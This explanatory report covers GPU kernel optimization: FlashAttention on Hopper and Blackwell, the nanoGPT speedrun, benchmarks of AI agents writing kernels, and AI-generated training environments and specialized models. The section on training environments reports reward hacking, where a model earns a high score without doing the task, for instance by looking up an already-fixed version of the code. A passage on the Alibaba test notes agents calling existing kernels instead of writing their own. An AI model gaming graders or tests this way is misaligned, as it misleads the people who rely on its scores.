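The second version reached only 35% on the H100, partly because it used an older instruction for multiplying matrices. Dao (2026) says in lecture slides that this instruction can reach at most two thirds of the H100's peak. The H100's new instruction runs in the background, so Shah and colleagues had some threads fetch data while others multiplied, and computed softmax for one tile during the multiplications for another. Overlapping more work in this way requires more registers (the chip's fastest storage), which leaves less room for large tiles. *Sim-FA* (2026) notes that the engineers chose the balance between overlap and tile size by timing the alternatives.

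PyTorch's post on FlexAttention and FlashAttention-4 explains that Blackwell, the B200's generation, no longer has that instruction, so FlashAttention-3 couldn't run on it at all. Blackwell also made exponentials as much of a bottleneck as matrix multiplication. For a tile of 128 by 128 scores, computed from vectors of length 128, attention needs 4 × 128³ multiplications and additions and 128² exponentials. Each processor block of an H100 does 4,096 multiplications and additions and 16 exponentials per clock cycle, so the tile takes 2,048 cycles of matrix work and 1,024 cycles of exponentials. The B200 doubled the rate for matrix work but not for exponentials, so each now takes 1,024 cycles.

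Zadouri and colleagues responded by computing some exponentials on the ordinary arithmetic units. They split 2^*x* into a whole power of two, which only requires changing a number's exponent bits, and a fractional part, which they approximate with a short polynomial. The polynomial's largest error is about 600 times that of the hardware unit, but rounding the result to 16 bits introduces a much larger error. Because the method uses up registers, the kernel applies it to only 10 to 25% of each row, a share the engineers tuned by experiment. They also skip the running correction unless the maximum has risen enough to change the scale by a factor of more than 256, since the final division corrects the result.

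Even within Blackwell, the exponential trick is more useful on some chips than others. The B300 computes 32 exponentials per cycle and the B200 computes 16, a difference that *FLAMIA* (2026) had to consider in its attention kernels. On the B300, the tile's exponentials take 512 cycles, so there is less reason to compute any of them in software.

Experts have kept finding improvements. FlashAttention-4 was up to 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's library at first, but NVIDIA added many of its techniques to newer versions of the library, which roughly caught up. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) then presented a kernel that beat FlashAttention-4 by 7.3% on average over 24 test cases. The new kernel was 1.5% slower in one category, the forward pass of causal attention, where the output for each token depends only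 on that token and earlier ones. A user who wants the best speed in every category would therefore have to keep both kernels.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants use eight H100 GPUs to train a small language model to a target loss as fast as possible. The target is 3.28 on a set of web text, according to snimu's copy of the contest's code repository, *Modded-NanoGPT*. That loss corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 27 equally likely next tokens (*e*^3.28 ≈ 27). The starting point was a 45-minute run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that reproduced the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which has 124 million weights.

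According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026 and brought the time down to 1.43 minutes. Most of the gain came early. The time fell to three minutes by January 2025, stayed there until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. In June 2026, an AI system cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, according to a post by Yiping Wang listed on Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026).

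Late records take a lot of work for a small gain. In May 2026 three Yale students took 0.6 seconds off the record, for a time of 81.2 seconds, after dozens of failed experiments. They added a learned control to each of many attention heads, and the model then reached the target in 30 fewer training steps (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*). At $2.74 per chip-hour, 0.6 seconds on eight H100s costs about 0.4 cents, so a day of an engineer's time at $4,000 would pay for itself after roughly a million runs. The same 0.7% saving on a training run like V3's would be worth $41,000, if the trick worked at that scale.

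METR doubts that training 124 million weights has much in common with training 100 billion or more. Some of the tricks do seem to transfer:

| Trick | What it does | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | Makes each update to a weight matrix about equally strong in every direction | Yes, DeepSeek-V4 uses it for most of its weights |
| Normalized queries and keys | Keeps attention scores from growing too large | Yes, DeepSeek-V4 does much the same |
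| Rotary position embedding | Marks where each token stands in the text | Yes, it came from outside the contest and is common in large models |
| Short and long attention windows | Limits some attention to nearby tokens | The idea does, but the window lengths suit this model |
| 8-bit output layer | Speeds up the last multiplication | Doubtful, since DeepSeek-V3 kept this layer in higher precision |
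| Cutting the last few training steps | Ends the run just as the loss reaches 3.28 | No |

Even Muon, which contest organizer Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, needed more work at scale. It operates on a whole matrix at once, but the usual way of dividing training among chips splits matrices up. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a new scheme that assigns whole matrices to chips, with padding typically taking up less than 10% of the memory involved.

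The speedrun has also helped nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small chat models cheaply. In a January 2026 post that Willison quoted, Karpathy credited the contest's repository with many of nanochat's recent improvements. By then, nanochat could train a model that beat the original GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests in three hours for about $73. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. According to the documentation on Mintlify, nanochat's developers had tuned the batch size, the amount of text per training step, on a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model worked better with a batch twice as large. They replaced the fixed batch size with a rule that sets it by the number of layers.

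### Narrow fit and few experts

All of this work depends on particular chips, sizes and number formats, and a small change in any of them can undo a gain. *MpFA* (2026) reports that the data-center and consumer versions of Blackwell need different attention kernels. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stores its experts' weights in 4 bits to save memory, but AMD's older MI250 chips have no 4-bit matrix units, so the software has to unpack the weights as it runs. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) found that this unpacking was one of several factors, besides memory speed, that affected performance. NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, adds new instructions, some of which Triton's *NVIDIA Rubin* documentation lists.

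Matrix sizes matter just as much. Engineers at Meta and AMD maintain a library of kernels for particular chips and test the kernels against lists of matrix sizes from real workloads. *TLX.ops* (Simpson, 2026) gives an example in which a better handoff between two stages of a kernel cut the time for a multiplication with dimensions 1,024, 12,800 and 1,152 by 2.2%. This is close to the 2% saving in the break-even examples, and a large company evidently found it worth a human engineer's time.

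Few people can do this work. FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 each have six authors, and three of them, Jay Shah, Vijay Thakkar and Tri Dao, worked on both. Shah also co-wrote the kernel that beat FlashAttention-4. Each version's paper appeared about two years or more after NVIDIA announced the chip it was written for. *AVO* (2026), which gave the job to AI agents, says that improving FlashAttention-4 further takes deep hardware expertise and repeated debugging and timing. Much of what the experts know is also hard to find. Many of the speedrun's improvements from 2025 had appeared only in the contest's repository, and DeepSeek could only guess why its fastest load instruction returned the right data.

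Better tools can let more people do this work. FlashAttention-4 is written in a kernel language embedded in Python and compiles in about 2.5 seconds, down from 55 for the previous version's forward pass. FlashAttention-4 reports that people with a few months of GPU programming experience can now add useful extensions, such as new rules for which tokens attend to which. They can reuse the tuned parts without knowing how to tune them for the next chip.

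## How well do AI agents do this work now?

Experts did much of their tuning by trial and error. They wrote a kernel, checked its answers, timed it, changed something and tried again. AI agents can now run this loop because a computer can do the checking and the timing. Suppose an agent has to speed up a model that takes 10 milliseconds to produce each token.

1. The agent profiles the model, which means running typical requests and recording how long each operation takes.
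2. It picks a slow operation. If attention takes 4 of the 10 milliseconds, doubling its speed saves 2, while even an infinitely fast kernel for a 0.1-millisecond operation would save only 1%.
3. It writes several candidate kernels. Agents often start in Triton, a fairly simple kernel language, and then translate the result into CUDA, NVIDIA's lower-level one.
4. It compiles the candidates and drops any that fail.
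5. It runs the rest and a slow, simple reference program on the same inputs, and rejects kernels whose answers differ by more than a set tolerance.
6. It times the correct kernels and keeps the fastest.
7. It reads the profiler's detailed measurements, such as how long the arithmetic units waited for data, and returns to step 3 with a new idea.
8. If a kernel wins only at some input sizes, the agent adds a dispatch rule, a few lines of code that send those sizes to the new kernel and the rest to the old one.

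Each dispatch rule adds a special case.

An agent can waste many rounds on small edits to a design that will never be fast. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by giving the best kernel so far to a fresh agent that sees only some of the earlier notes. Its agent also makes only one type of change per round, such as a new tile size or memory layout, so that the log shows what caused each gain. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) times each candidate on a few inputs, then runs the best one on the full workload, because a kernel that is fastest at one size can still be slower than others on average.

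### From single operations to a whole model pass

In May 2025, Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang described an early version of the loop at Stanford in *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn't Mean to Publish (Yet)*. They used ten problems from KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write faster kernels to replace ordinary PyTorch code. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first described optimizations in words, then wrote several kernels for each idea. The fastest kernels became the starting points for the next round. Most of the best kernels appeared in the last two of the five rounds.

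The benchmark fixes the size of each problem, so a kernel doesn't have to be fast at any other. The researchers published five:

| Operation | Problem size | Speed relative to PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 4,096 by 4,096 | 101% |
| Softmax | 4,096 rows of 65,536 numbers | 112% |
| Convolution | 100 images of 224 by 224 pixels | 180% |
| Layer normalization | 16 by 64 by 256 by 256 | 484% |
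| Convolution fused with two later steps | 100 images of 224 by 224 pixels | 290% |

The first version of the convolution kernel took 7.02 milliseconds, about five times as long as PyTorch's 1.41. Turning the convolution into a 16-bit matrix multiplication cut the time to 3.46 milliseconds, and reusing some index calculations cut it to 1.37. The researchers wrote one of the ideas along the way themselves. The published kernel takes about 0.78 milliseconds. Some of the speed came from less precise arithmetic, because PyTorch's version used 32-bit numbers and the test's tolerance allowed the new kernel to use 16-bit ones.

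Google DeepMind announced its own optimization agent in the same month. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and a database selects which programs to show the models next. The white paper, also called *AlphaEvolve*, explains that the database keeps a varied set of programs as well as the best ones, so that the search continues to explore.

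AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication kernel used in training Gemini. This made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up only about a twentieth of that time. The work took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. But a 1% saving on a $100 million training run is $1 million, so a company with a run of that size could have afforded to pay a person to do it anyway.

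AlphaEvolve's most valuable result was probably a short, general rule it wrote for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and it had been in production for over a year when Google announced AlphaEvolve. Google valued the rule's readability because readable code is easier to debug, predict and deploy. This matters because the rule affects jobs across the whole company, so a mistake could be very expensive.

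Google has accepted less intuitive designs for circuits, which have an exact specification. AlphaEvolve's first change to a circuit in a Google chip had to pass strict checks that the circuit still computed the same function. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quoted chief scientist Jeff Dean describing another circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of chips.

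Anthropic has a record of progress from a hiring test, as Hume explains in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. Tristan Hume, a lead on the company's performance team, asked applicants to speed up a program on a simulated AI chip, and about 1,000 people took the test. Claude Opus 4 then beat nearly all of them within the four-hour limit. Hume made the test harder and cut it to two hours, and Opus 4.5 matched the best human score at that length too. Anthropic released the test to the public with these results, in clock cycles:

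| Model and time | Cycles |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session (about the best human score in two hours) | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours with an improved harness | 1,363 |

The original starting program took 147,734 cycles, according to Mintlify, so the last result is about 108 times as fast. The best human solution with no time limit was still substantially faster when Hume wrote, but Anthropic and OpenAI have released several stronger models since.

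During one run, Opus 4.5 stopped because it had concluded that memory bandwidth ruled out any further gain. Most people who take the test reach the same conclusion. When Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, but not how to reach it, it found the trick. Having a target seems to help an agent a good deal. This is one reason to calculate the roofline (the fastest a kernel could run on a given chip) before starting, as Yang and colleagues' agent does.

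By July 2026 an agent could write a megakernel, which fuses a whole model pass into one kernel. In a test called KernelBench-Mega, a megakernel by Anthropic's Claude Fable ran 18.71 times as fast as an optimized PyTorch baseline on a Blackwell workstation chip, with one kernel launch per token. The other high-scoring entries needed 4 to 14 launches, according to *Import AI 464*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark. The best of them, by Claude Opus 4.8, was 14.4 times as fast as the baseline. Fable's megakernel was therefore only 30% faster than a good set of separate kernels, so most of its gain over the baseline must have come from optimizations that don't require a megakernel.

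That last 30% may not carry over to the next chip. A speaker quoted by Latent Space, an AI newsletter and podcast, claimed that the design of NVIDIA's Rubin chips "kills mega kernels". The newsletter was more cautious, noting that Rubin removes one of the delays that had justified this kind of fusion but that some physical constraints remain.

### Agents against production kernels

Yang and colleagues at Alibaba wanted to know whether agents could replace the kernels a company actually runs. They recorded the software running on clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips and selected 30 operations at 440 input sizes.

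Their score for a kernel is its roofline time divided by its actual time. The roofline time is the larger of the time the chip needs to do the arithmetic at peak speed and the time it needs to move the data at full memory bandwidth. If an operation needs at least 0.1 milliseconds and the kernel takes 1 millisecond, the score is 10%. The total score weights each operation by its share of chip time in production. Attention counts for 36% of the total, and the top five operations for 64%.

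GPT-5.5 reached 10.7% of the roofline, the most of the six agents. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 5.9%, and the other four stayed below 5%. No agent matched the deployed kernel on the median operation. Opus 4.7's code ran at 99% of the deployed kernel's speed, GPT-5.5's at 85%, and the other agents' at 12 to 33%.

Deployed kernels don't reach the roofline either, so the score of 10.7% is less poor than it sounds. On one attention workload, the production kernel reached about 36% of the roofline. The median of 99% means that Opus 4.7's kernels ran at least 99% as fast as the deployed ones on half of the operations it could do, but it did much worse on the operations that take up the most chip time.

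Many of those are limited by arithmetic. Opus 4.7 reached a median of 20.7% of the roofline on operations limited by memory bandwidth, but only 0.9% on those limited by arithmetic, where GPT-5.5 reached 7.4%. Keeping the matrix units busy is harder than keeping data flowing, because it requires the careful tiling and overlapping that took years to develop in FlashAttention.

The test was also deliberately unfamiliar. The agents had to write kernels for a non-NVIDIA chip in FlyDSL, a language almost absent from their training data. Some got correct answers by calling existing kernels instead of writing their own.

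Two of the models did far better with the full profiling loop. Yang and colleagues gave them a library of 298 existing kernels and 244 documents on optimization, and tested three operations at one size each. The table shows speed relative to the deployed kernel.

| Operation | Opus 4.7 alone | Opus 4.7 with loop | Qwen3.7-Max alone | Qwen3.7-Max with loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent step of a linear-attention layer | 0.04 | 1.31 | 0.03 | 1.20 |
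| Attention over a full sequence | 0.78 | 1.17 | 0.17 | 1.11 |
| Attention while generating text | 0.71 | 1.27 | 0.10 | 1.06 |

All six kernels from the loop ran faster than the deployed ones, though each result comes from a single timed run. The agents also built on existing code. For the recurrent step, they adapted a FlyDSL kernel from the library.

The attention workload is a good example of useful special-casing. Its vectors have length 72, which is awkward to divide into tiles for the chip's matrix units. The deployed kernel has to handle many shapes and reached 36% of the roofline on this one. The kernel that Opus 4.7 tuned for this shape reached 42%.

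### Do agents still need experts?

In a 2026 contest to write kernels for B200 chips, teams could let an AI agent work alone or have people guide it. Shui and colleagues at Baidu made guided kernels for all five operations, and these ran 1.12 to 29.68 times as fast as the kernels in FlashInfer, a library for serving language models. Their unguided kernels took 1.35 to 13.25 times as long as the guided ones, and two were slower than FlashInfer's.

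*SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. In the track for gated delta networks, an alternative to standard attention that needs less compute, the team's unguided entry won and its guided entry came second. No person wrote or edited kernel code for either entry.

The two teams meant different things by guidance. On Kamahori's team at the University of Washington, a person mostly typed one-sentence suggestions about what to try next. Baidu's engineers collected reference kernels, switched between GPT and Claude models when progress stalled, and decided which kernels to keep. They also used a separate search program for the unguided entries, so guidance wasn't the only difference between their guided and unguided entries. The Washington team had newer models, which may have needed less guidance.

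*D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of guidance more cleanly and included a much newer model. Five models attempted 26 tasks on B200 GPUs, with up to 350 turns per task. Each model did every task twice, once alone and once with a written explanation of an expert's design, but not the expert's code. One task is the central step of Muon, the training method from the nanoGPT speedrun. The obvious program updates a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix five times. The expert design does most of the computation on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices and updates the large one only twice.

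Dividing each model's score by the experts' gives its average speed relative to theirs:

| Model | Alone | With the expert's design |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 115% | 143% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 86% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51% | 58% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 59% |

The bottom two include a penalty for tasks the models failed. GPT-6 Astra beat the experts without any help, which is the strongest result so far for AI-written kernels. It did even better after reading the experts' designs, so it hadn't found all of their ideas itself.

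The comparison may favor the agents somewhat. The experts' kernels come from systems such as vLLM (a popular program for serving language models) and FlashAttention, and have to work for many users. The agents knew the few sizes in the test and could tune their kernels for them. If this tuning explains some of GPT-6 Astra's lead, that supports the prediction about special cases, since a cheap agent could tune kernels for any company's sizes.

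### Baselines, workloads and model versions

The same kernels can look spectacular or mediocre depending on the baseline:

| Kernels | Compared with general code | Compared with tuned kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Guided kernel for generating text with a gated delta network (Shui and colleagues) | 7,970 times as fast as a PyTorch reference | 1.12 times as fast as FlashInfer |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone, average of 26 tasks (Li and colleagues) | 25 times as fast as a PyTorch reference | 0.59 times as fast as the experts |
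| GPT-5.5, median operation (Yang and colleagues) | 3.06 times as fast as PyTorch's compiler | 0.85 times as fast as the deployed kernel |

A PyTorch reference program only has to be correct and easy to read, so a large speedup over it mostly reflects how slow the reference is. A company should compare a new kernel with whatever it would otherwise run. For a common operation on a common chip, that is usually an expert's kernel, and the gain will be small. For an unusual operation, the alternative may be plain PyTorch.

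The choice of workload matters about as much. PyTorch's KernelAgent reached 89% of the roofline on an H100, while the best agent at Alibaba reached 10.7%. But KernelAgent worked on 100 simple benchmark tasks and used hardware measurements. Most of the Alibaba score depends on a few difficult operations, which the agents had to write in an unfamiliar language for an unfamiliar chip.

Results also go out of date quickly. On Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra's kernels were on average almost twice as fast as those of Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than any Claude model in the Alibaba test. GPT-6 Astra might therefore do much better than 10.7% on Alibaba's operations. We can't tell how much better, because Li and colleagues used Triton, which models handle well, and allowed a long loop with profiling.

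### What companies run

The clearest production uses are at Google and Meta, though both are self-reported. Google regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design its AI chips. In two days, AlphaEvolve also found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache (a small, fast memory), work that had previously taken people months. In Spanner, Google's large database, it cut by 20% the extra data written to storage. These systems serve many workloads, so the gains aren't special cases for one model or input size.

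Meta's deployment is closer to the prediction. The company uses an agent to optimize kernels for various recommendation models on several generations of NVIDIA and AMD chips and on its own accelerators. Language models were trained on little or no code for Meta's accelerators, so the agent looks up the rules for those chips in a database. Cheap labor is especially useful for chips like these because few outside experts can write code for them.

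The work of Anthropic's performance engineers has changed. Hume says it now includes difficult debugging, system design, working out how to verify that systems are correct, and making Claude's code "simpler and more elegant". So Claude apparently writes much of this code, and people spend time removing complexity from it.

Other vendors have published large gains without showing how widely anyone uses the kernels:

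- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, let a group of agents work for three weeks on 235 kernel problems for Blackwell chips. The company reports an average speedup of 38%.
- AMD's *GEAK Agent-Driven Optimization of the DeepSeekV4 MLA Kernel* reports that a new attention kernel more than doubled the throughput of DeepSeek-V4. The figure is for one AMD chip, the MI355, with inputs of about 8,000 tokens, outputs of about 1,000, and 32 requests at once. The agent's work included moving the operation from PyTorch to Triton, so the starting point may have been slow.
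- Databricks, a data company, reports kernels for parts of the Qwen 3.5 122B model that run 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best in vLLM.

The Databricks engineers Li, Khudia and Jin wanted special cases from the start. In *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, they ask why a model with a billion weights should use the same kernel as one with a trillion. For one operation in Qwen, their agent split the search by input shape. It produced a kernel for single requests that was 1.5 times as fast as the reference and another for batches of four that was 1.6 times as fast. The engineers consider the second kernel safe only for that exact shape. They describe such kernels as parts that could go into a production system, but have not reported using them to serve customers.

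Databricks also found that checking drafts takes more effort than writing them. Agents can produce many drafts in parallel, but each check has to run on a real GPU, in isolation and more than once. By Yang and colleagues' figures, GPT-5.5 wrote about 46,000 tokens for each operation it got fully right, and Opus 4.7 wrote about 236,000. At an assumed $50 per million tokens, that is about $2 to $12 per operation, not counting the text the models read or the chip time for tests. In the break-even rule, *L* is already tiny for a single draft, and *V* is a much larger part of the cost.

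Agents have started to specialize whole serving programs too. Kamahori and colleagues' VibeServe writes the scheduler, memory management and other parts of a serving program for one model, chip and workload. Its programs only matched vLLM and a similar program on a mainstream setup that engineers had already optimized heavily. On less common setups, they were 1.69 to 6.27 times as fast, which fits the break-even rule.

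### From a fast kernel to a faster model

A kernel that is faster when tested alone can slow down the model that uses it. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a convolution kernel that was much faster than the original in a separate test, where both loaded their data from main memory. Inside the model, that data was still in a cache because the previous layer had just produced it. The original kernel benefited more from the cache than the new one did, so replacing it made the whole model slower.

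Other problems appear only after installation. A kernel may read slightly past the end of its data, which does no harm in a small test but crashes the full model. Or it may speed up attention for long prompts but not when the model generates one token at a time. Zeng and colleagues therefore treat prompt processing and token generation as separate tasks when they behave differently. Their agent accepts a kernel only if it makes the full model faster, and adds code that checks each input's shape and falls back to the original kernel for shapes the agent hasn't optimized.

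On ten language model workloads, this made the models 3.91 times as fast on average on A100s and 6.98 times as fast on H100s. The baseline was plain PyTorch, which runs operations one at a time. The agent's attention kernels were competitive with FlashAttention at some sizes and slower at others.

The agent decides what to optimize by adding up each component's share of the running time in prompt processing and text generation, weighted by how much each phase matters in the workload. Suppose component A takes 50% of the time for processing prompts and 10% for generating text, while component B takes 20% and 30%. If prompt processing gets 80% of the weight, A scores 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%) and B scores 22%, so the agent starts with A. If users then start asking for long replies and the weight on prompt processing falls to 20%, A drops to 18% and B rises to 28%. The kernel for A still works,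 but B is now the better target. A company that wants to keep its software closely fitted to its workload would have to profile again after such a change, and probably repeat some of the search, just as it would after switching to a new model or chip.

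## Does special-casing reach training data, models and agents as well as code?

Engineers can tailor a model's answers as well as the code that runs the model. For a particular job, they can build training tasks, train or design a model, or write instructions and tools for an agent. AI can now do much of this work too.

Special cases are harder to remove from a trained model than from code. An engineer can delete one of the fifty matrix kernels in the earlier example and send its calls back to the general kernel. Suppose instead that a company trains one model on fifty kinds of spreadsheet. It can still list the fifty sets of training tasks, but training adjusted the same weights for all of them, so the model has no separate part for each kind that an engineer could delete. The only sure way to remove one is to train the model again without it.

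### Training environments

A training environment is a simulated task with an automatic grader. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment startups for an Epoch AI newsletter, give the example of a working copy of Excel. The model gets a written request, such as one for a pivot table of revenue by region, and uses tools to act in the spreadsheet. A program then grades the result by comparing it with a reference solution.

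The model attempts each task many times, and training reinforces whatever the successful attempts did. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing because there is no difference to learn from. Several interviewees therefore wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of at least one success. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Environments therefore go out of date as models improve, much as kernels do when the chips change.

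Most of an environment is ordinary software, which AI writes cheaply. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to generate 1,000 environments, each with ten tasks, starting from the names of 100 popular websites. The average environment has about 2,000 lines of code, 18 database tables and 35 tools, and cost about 57 cents in model fees. To save money, the researchers accepted errors in up to 10% of the output at each stage. They had a language model make the final grading decision because the generated checks were sometimes wrong.

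AI companies also use AI to generate training environments. At a July 2025 workshop run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an employee of a leading AI company said he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand environments, far more than he could have made alone. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports the anecdote but not how good the environments were or how many the company used. Published counts are similar or larger. An agent built 1,827 environments for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), and *GLM-5* (2026) used more than 10,000 coding environments, drawn from thousands of software projects in nine programming languages.

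### Should a training task be cheap?

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, predicted that labs would soon want fewer, more expensive tasks. They expected each attempt at a task to use 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, the list price of xAI's Grok 4, and with 64 attempts, the compute for one task would cost $480 per training run, or $2,400 over five runs. They argued that data and compute are complements, so a lab that saves money on the task wastes the compute. They expected labs to pay a few thousand dollars per task, mostly for full-time experts who spend months learning a field and building tasks by hand. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks.

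Suppose an expert's task costs $2,000 to build and a generated one costs $1. If each also uses $2,400 of compute at list price, the totals are $4,400 and $2,401, so the expert's task is the better buy if the model learns at least 1.83 times as much from it. But list prices include a profit. If the same compute costs the lab $800, the break-even ratio rises to 3.5.

The argument is a reason to put more work into each task, but agents can do that work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a series of agents that build coding tasks. One agent checks that a software project runs and can be tested automatically, then designs a task from it. Another sets up the files and tests, and removes anything that gives away the solution. Several agents attempt the task. An inspector reviews the attempts and looks for errors and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes what the inspector finds. DeepSeek used standard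 training methods for this model and attributed "essentially all" of the gains from this stage of training to better data and environments.

Generated environments can be very cheap, even with checking. The methods that *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compared used 2.27 to 2.88 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments, and discarded about as many other environments. At $15 per million tokens, each verified environment costs at most 43 cents. These environments are presumably much simpler than the tasks Mechanize has in mind.

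AI developers still buy human work, though. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task, with $20,000 possible but rare, so the typical price was somewhat below Mechanize's prediction. According to SemiAnalysis, copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report that the data company Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to human experts, which would be about $410 million in six months. That covers all kinds of training data and evaluation, not only environments.

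Estimates of total spending on environments vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing, put Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and projected that it would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Either way, compute costs much more. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, $1 billion is about 2.5% of a year's compute spending.

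Quality seems to limit the number of useful environments more than the cost of writing them does. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by looking up a later version of the program in which the bug is already fixed. One founder said that preventing it takes "many many iterations". *AI 数据公司凶猛* (硅星人, 2026), a Chinese trade report, found that model companies now buy more carefully. They train with and without a supplier's data to see what it adds, and blacklist suppliers whose data is a mess. According to the same report, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding tasks, after a check of 138 tasks found serious problems in 59.4%. In the break-even rule, all this work is part of *V*, the cost of checking.

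### Does a model learn only the tasks it trains on?

Building an environment for one spreadsheet job is special-case work, but training on it may affect the model much more broadly. Wang and colleagues trained agents only on their generated environments, which were not tailored to any benchmark, and the agents improved on three outside tests of tool use. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) likewise used file, search and coding environments to train one general agent, but warns that realistic environments with too little variety teach a model only a few workflows.

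In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described a future in which AI never gains this breadth. It would be extremely good at everything people put into a training environment but still fall short in the real world, so labs would have to keep adding environments job by job. Millidge thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalizes to some extent.

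DeepSeek builds some environments from particular failures. Employees send in cases where the model did badly, and the pipeline reconstructs the tools, the user's behavior and the conditions of the failure so that the model can practice on them. In ordinary software, a programmer might fix such a failure with an "if" statement, which anyone could later find and remove. DeepSeek can keep the environment on file, but the correction is spread through the weights, mixed with everything else the model learned.

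### Specialized models

A company can also train a whole model for one kind of work. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V4-Pro for one field and raised its average score there from 70.16% to 76.74%. Its scores on five general tests stayed about level or rose. But specialization often makes a model worse at other work. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) made five specialists from one model that reads images and text, for jobs such as reading documents and operating software. Each was the best of the five in its own field and worse than others outside it. Cheap labor should make such models more common if a shortage of talent is what limits them, as one of Forethought's interviewees thought.

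A company can offer several specialists as one product by putting a router in front of them, a small program or model that decides which specialist gets each request. This keeps the special cases separate, so the company can list its specialists, test each one, and withdraw one without changing the others. But it has to keep them all loaded. Forty models the size of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion weights each, would take up about 11 terabytes at half a byte per weight, and the chips holding a rarely used specialist would often be idle.

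An engineer can keep specialists apart with fewer new parameters by freezing the shared weights and training a small correction for each job, called a low-rank adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter consists of two thin matrices with 131,072 numbers in total, under 1% of the original 16.8 million. The adapter is a separate file, so the company can remove the whole specialty by switching it off. An engineer cannot easily remove a single habit within that specialty, because the training is still spread over thousands of numbers.

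DeepSeek merges its specialists instead. For *DeepSeek-V4*, it trained separate models for mathematics, coding, agent work, following instructions and other domains, then taught a single model to imitate them all. This is on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and at each token the specialist for that domain gives its own probabilities for what should come next. Training then reduces the difference between the student's probabilities *p* and the teacher's *q*, measured by the reverse KL divergence:

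Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

Suppose only two next tokens are possible. The student assigns each a probability of 50%, and the teacher assigns them 90% and 10%. The loss is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, and it falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Every teacher's corrections update the same weights, so no part of the student is reserved for the coding teacher or the mathematics teacher.

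DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash learned from more than 40 teachers this way. The best teacher for a domain could come from an earlier stage of development or have a different design from the student. So DeepSeek builds dozens of specialists, as the cheap-labor prediction suggests, but users get one general model. The released weights alone don't show how many specialists went into it.

### Architectures

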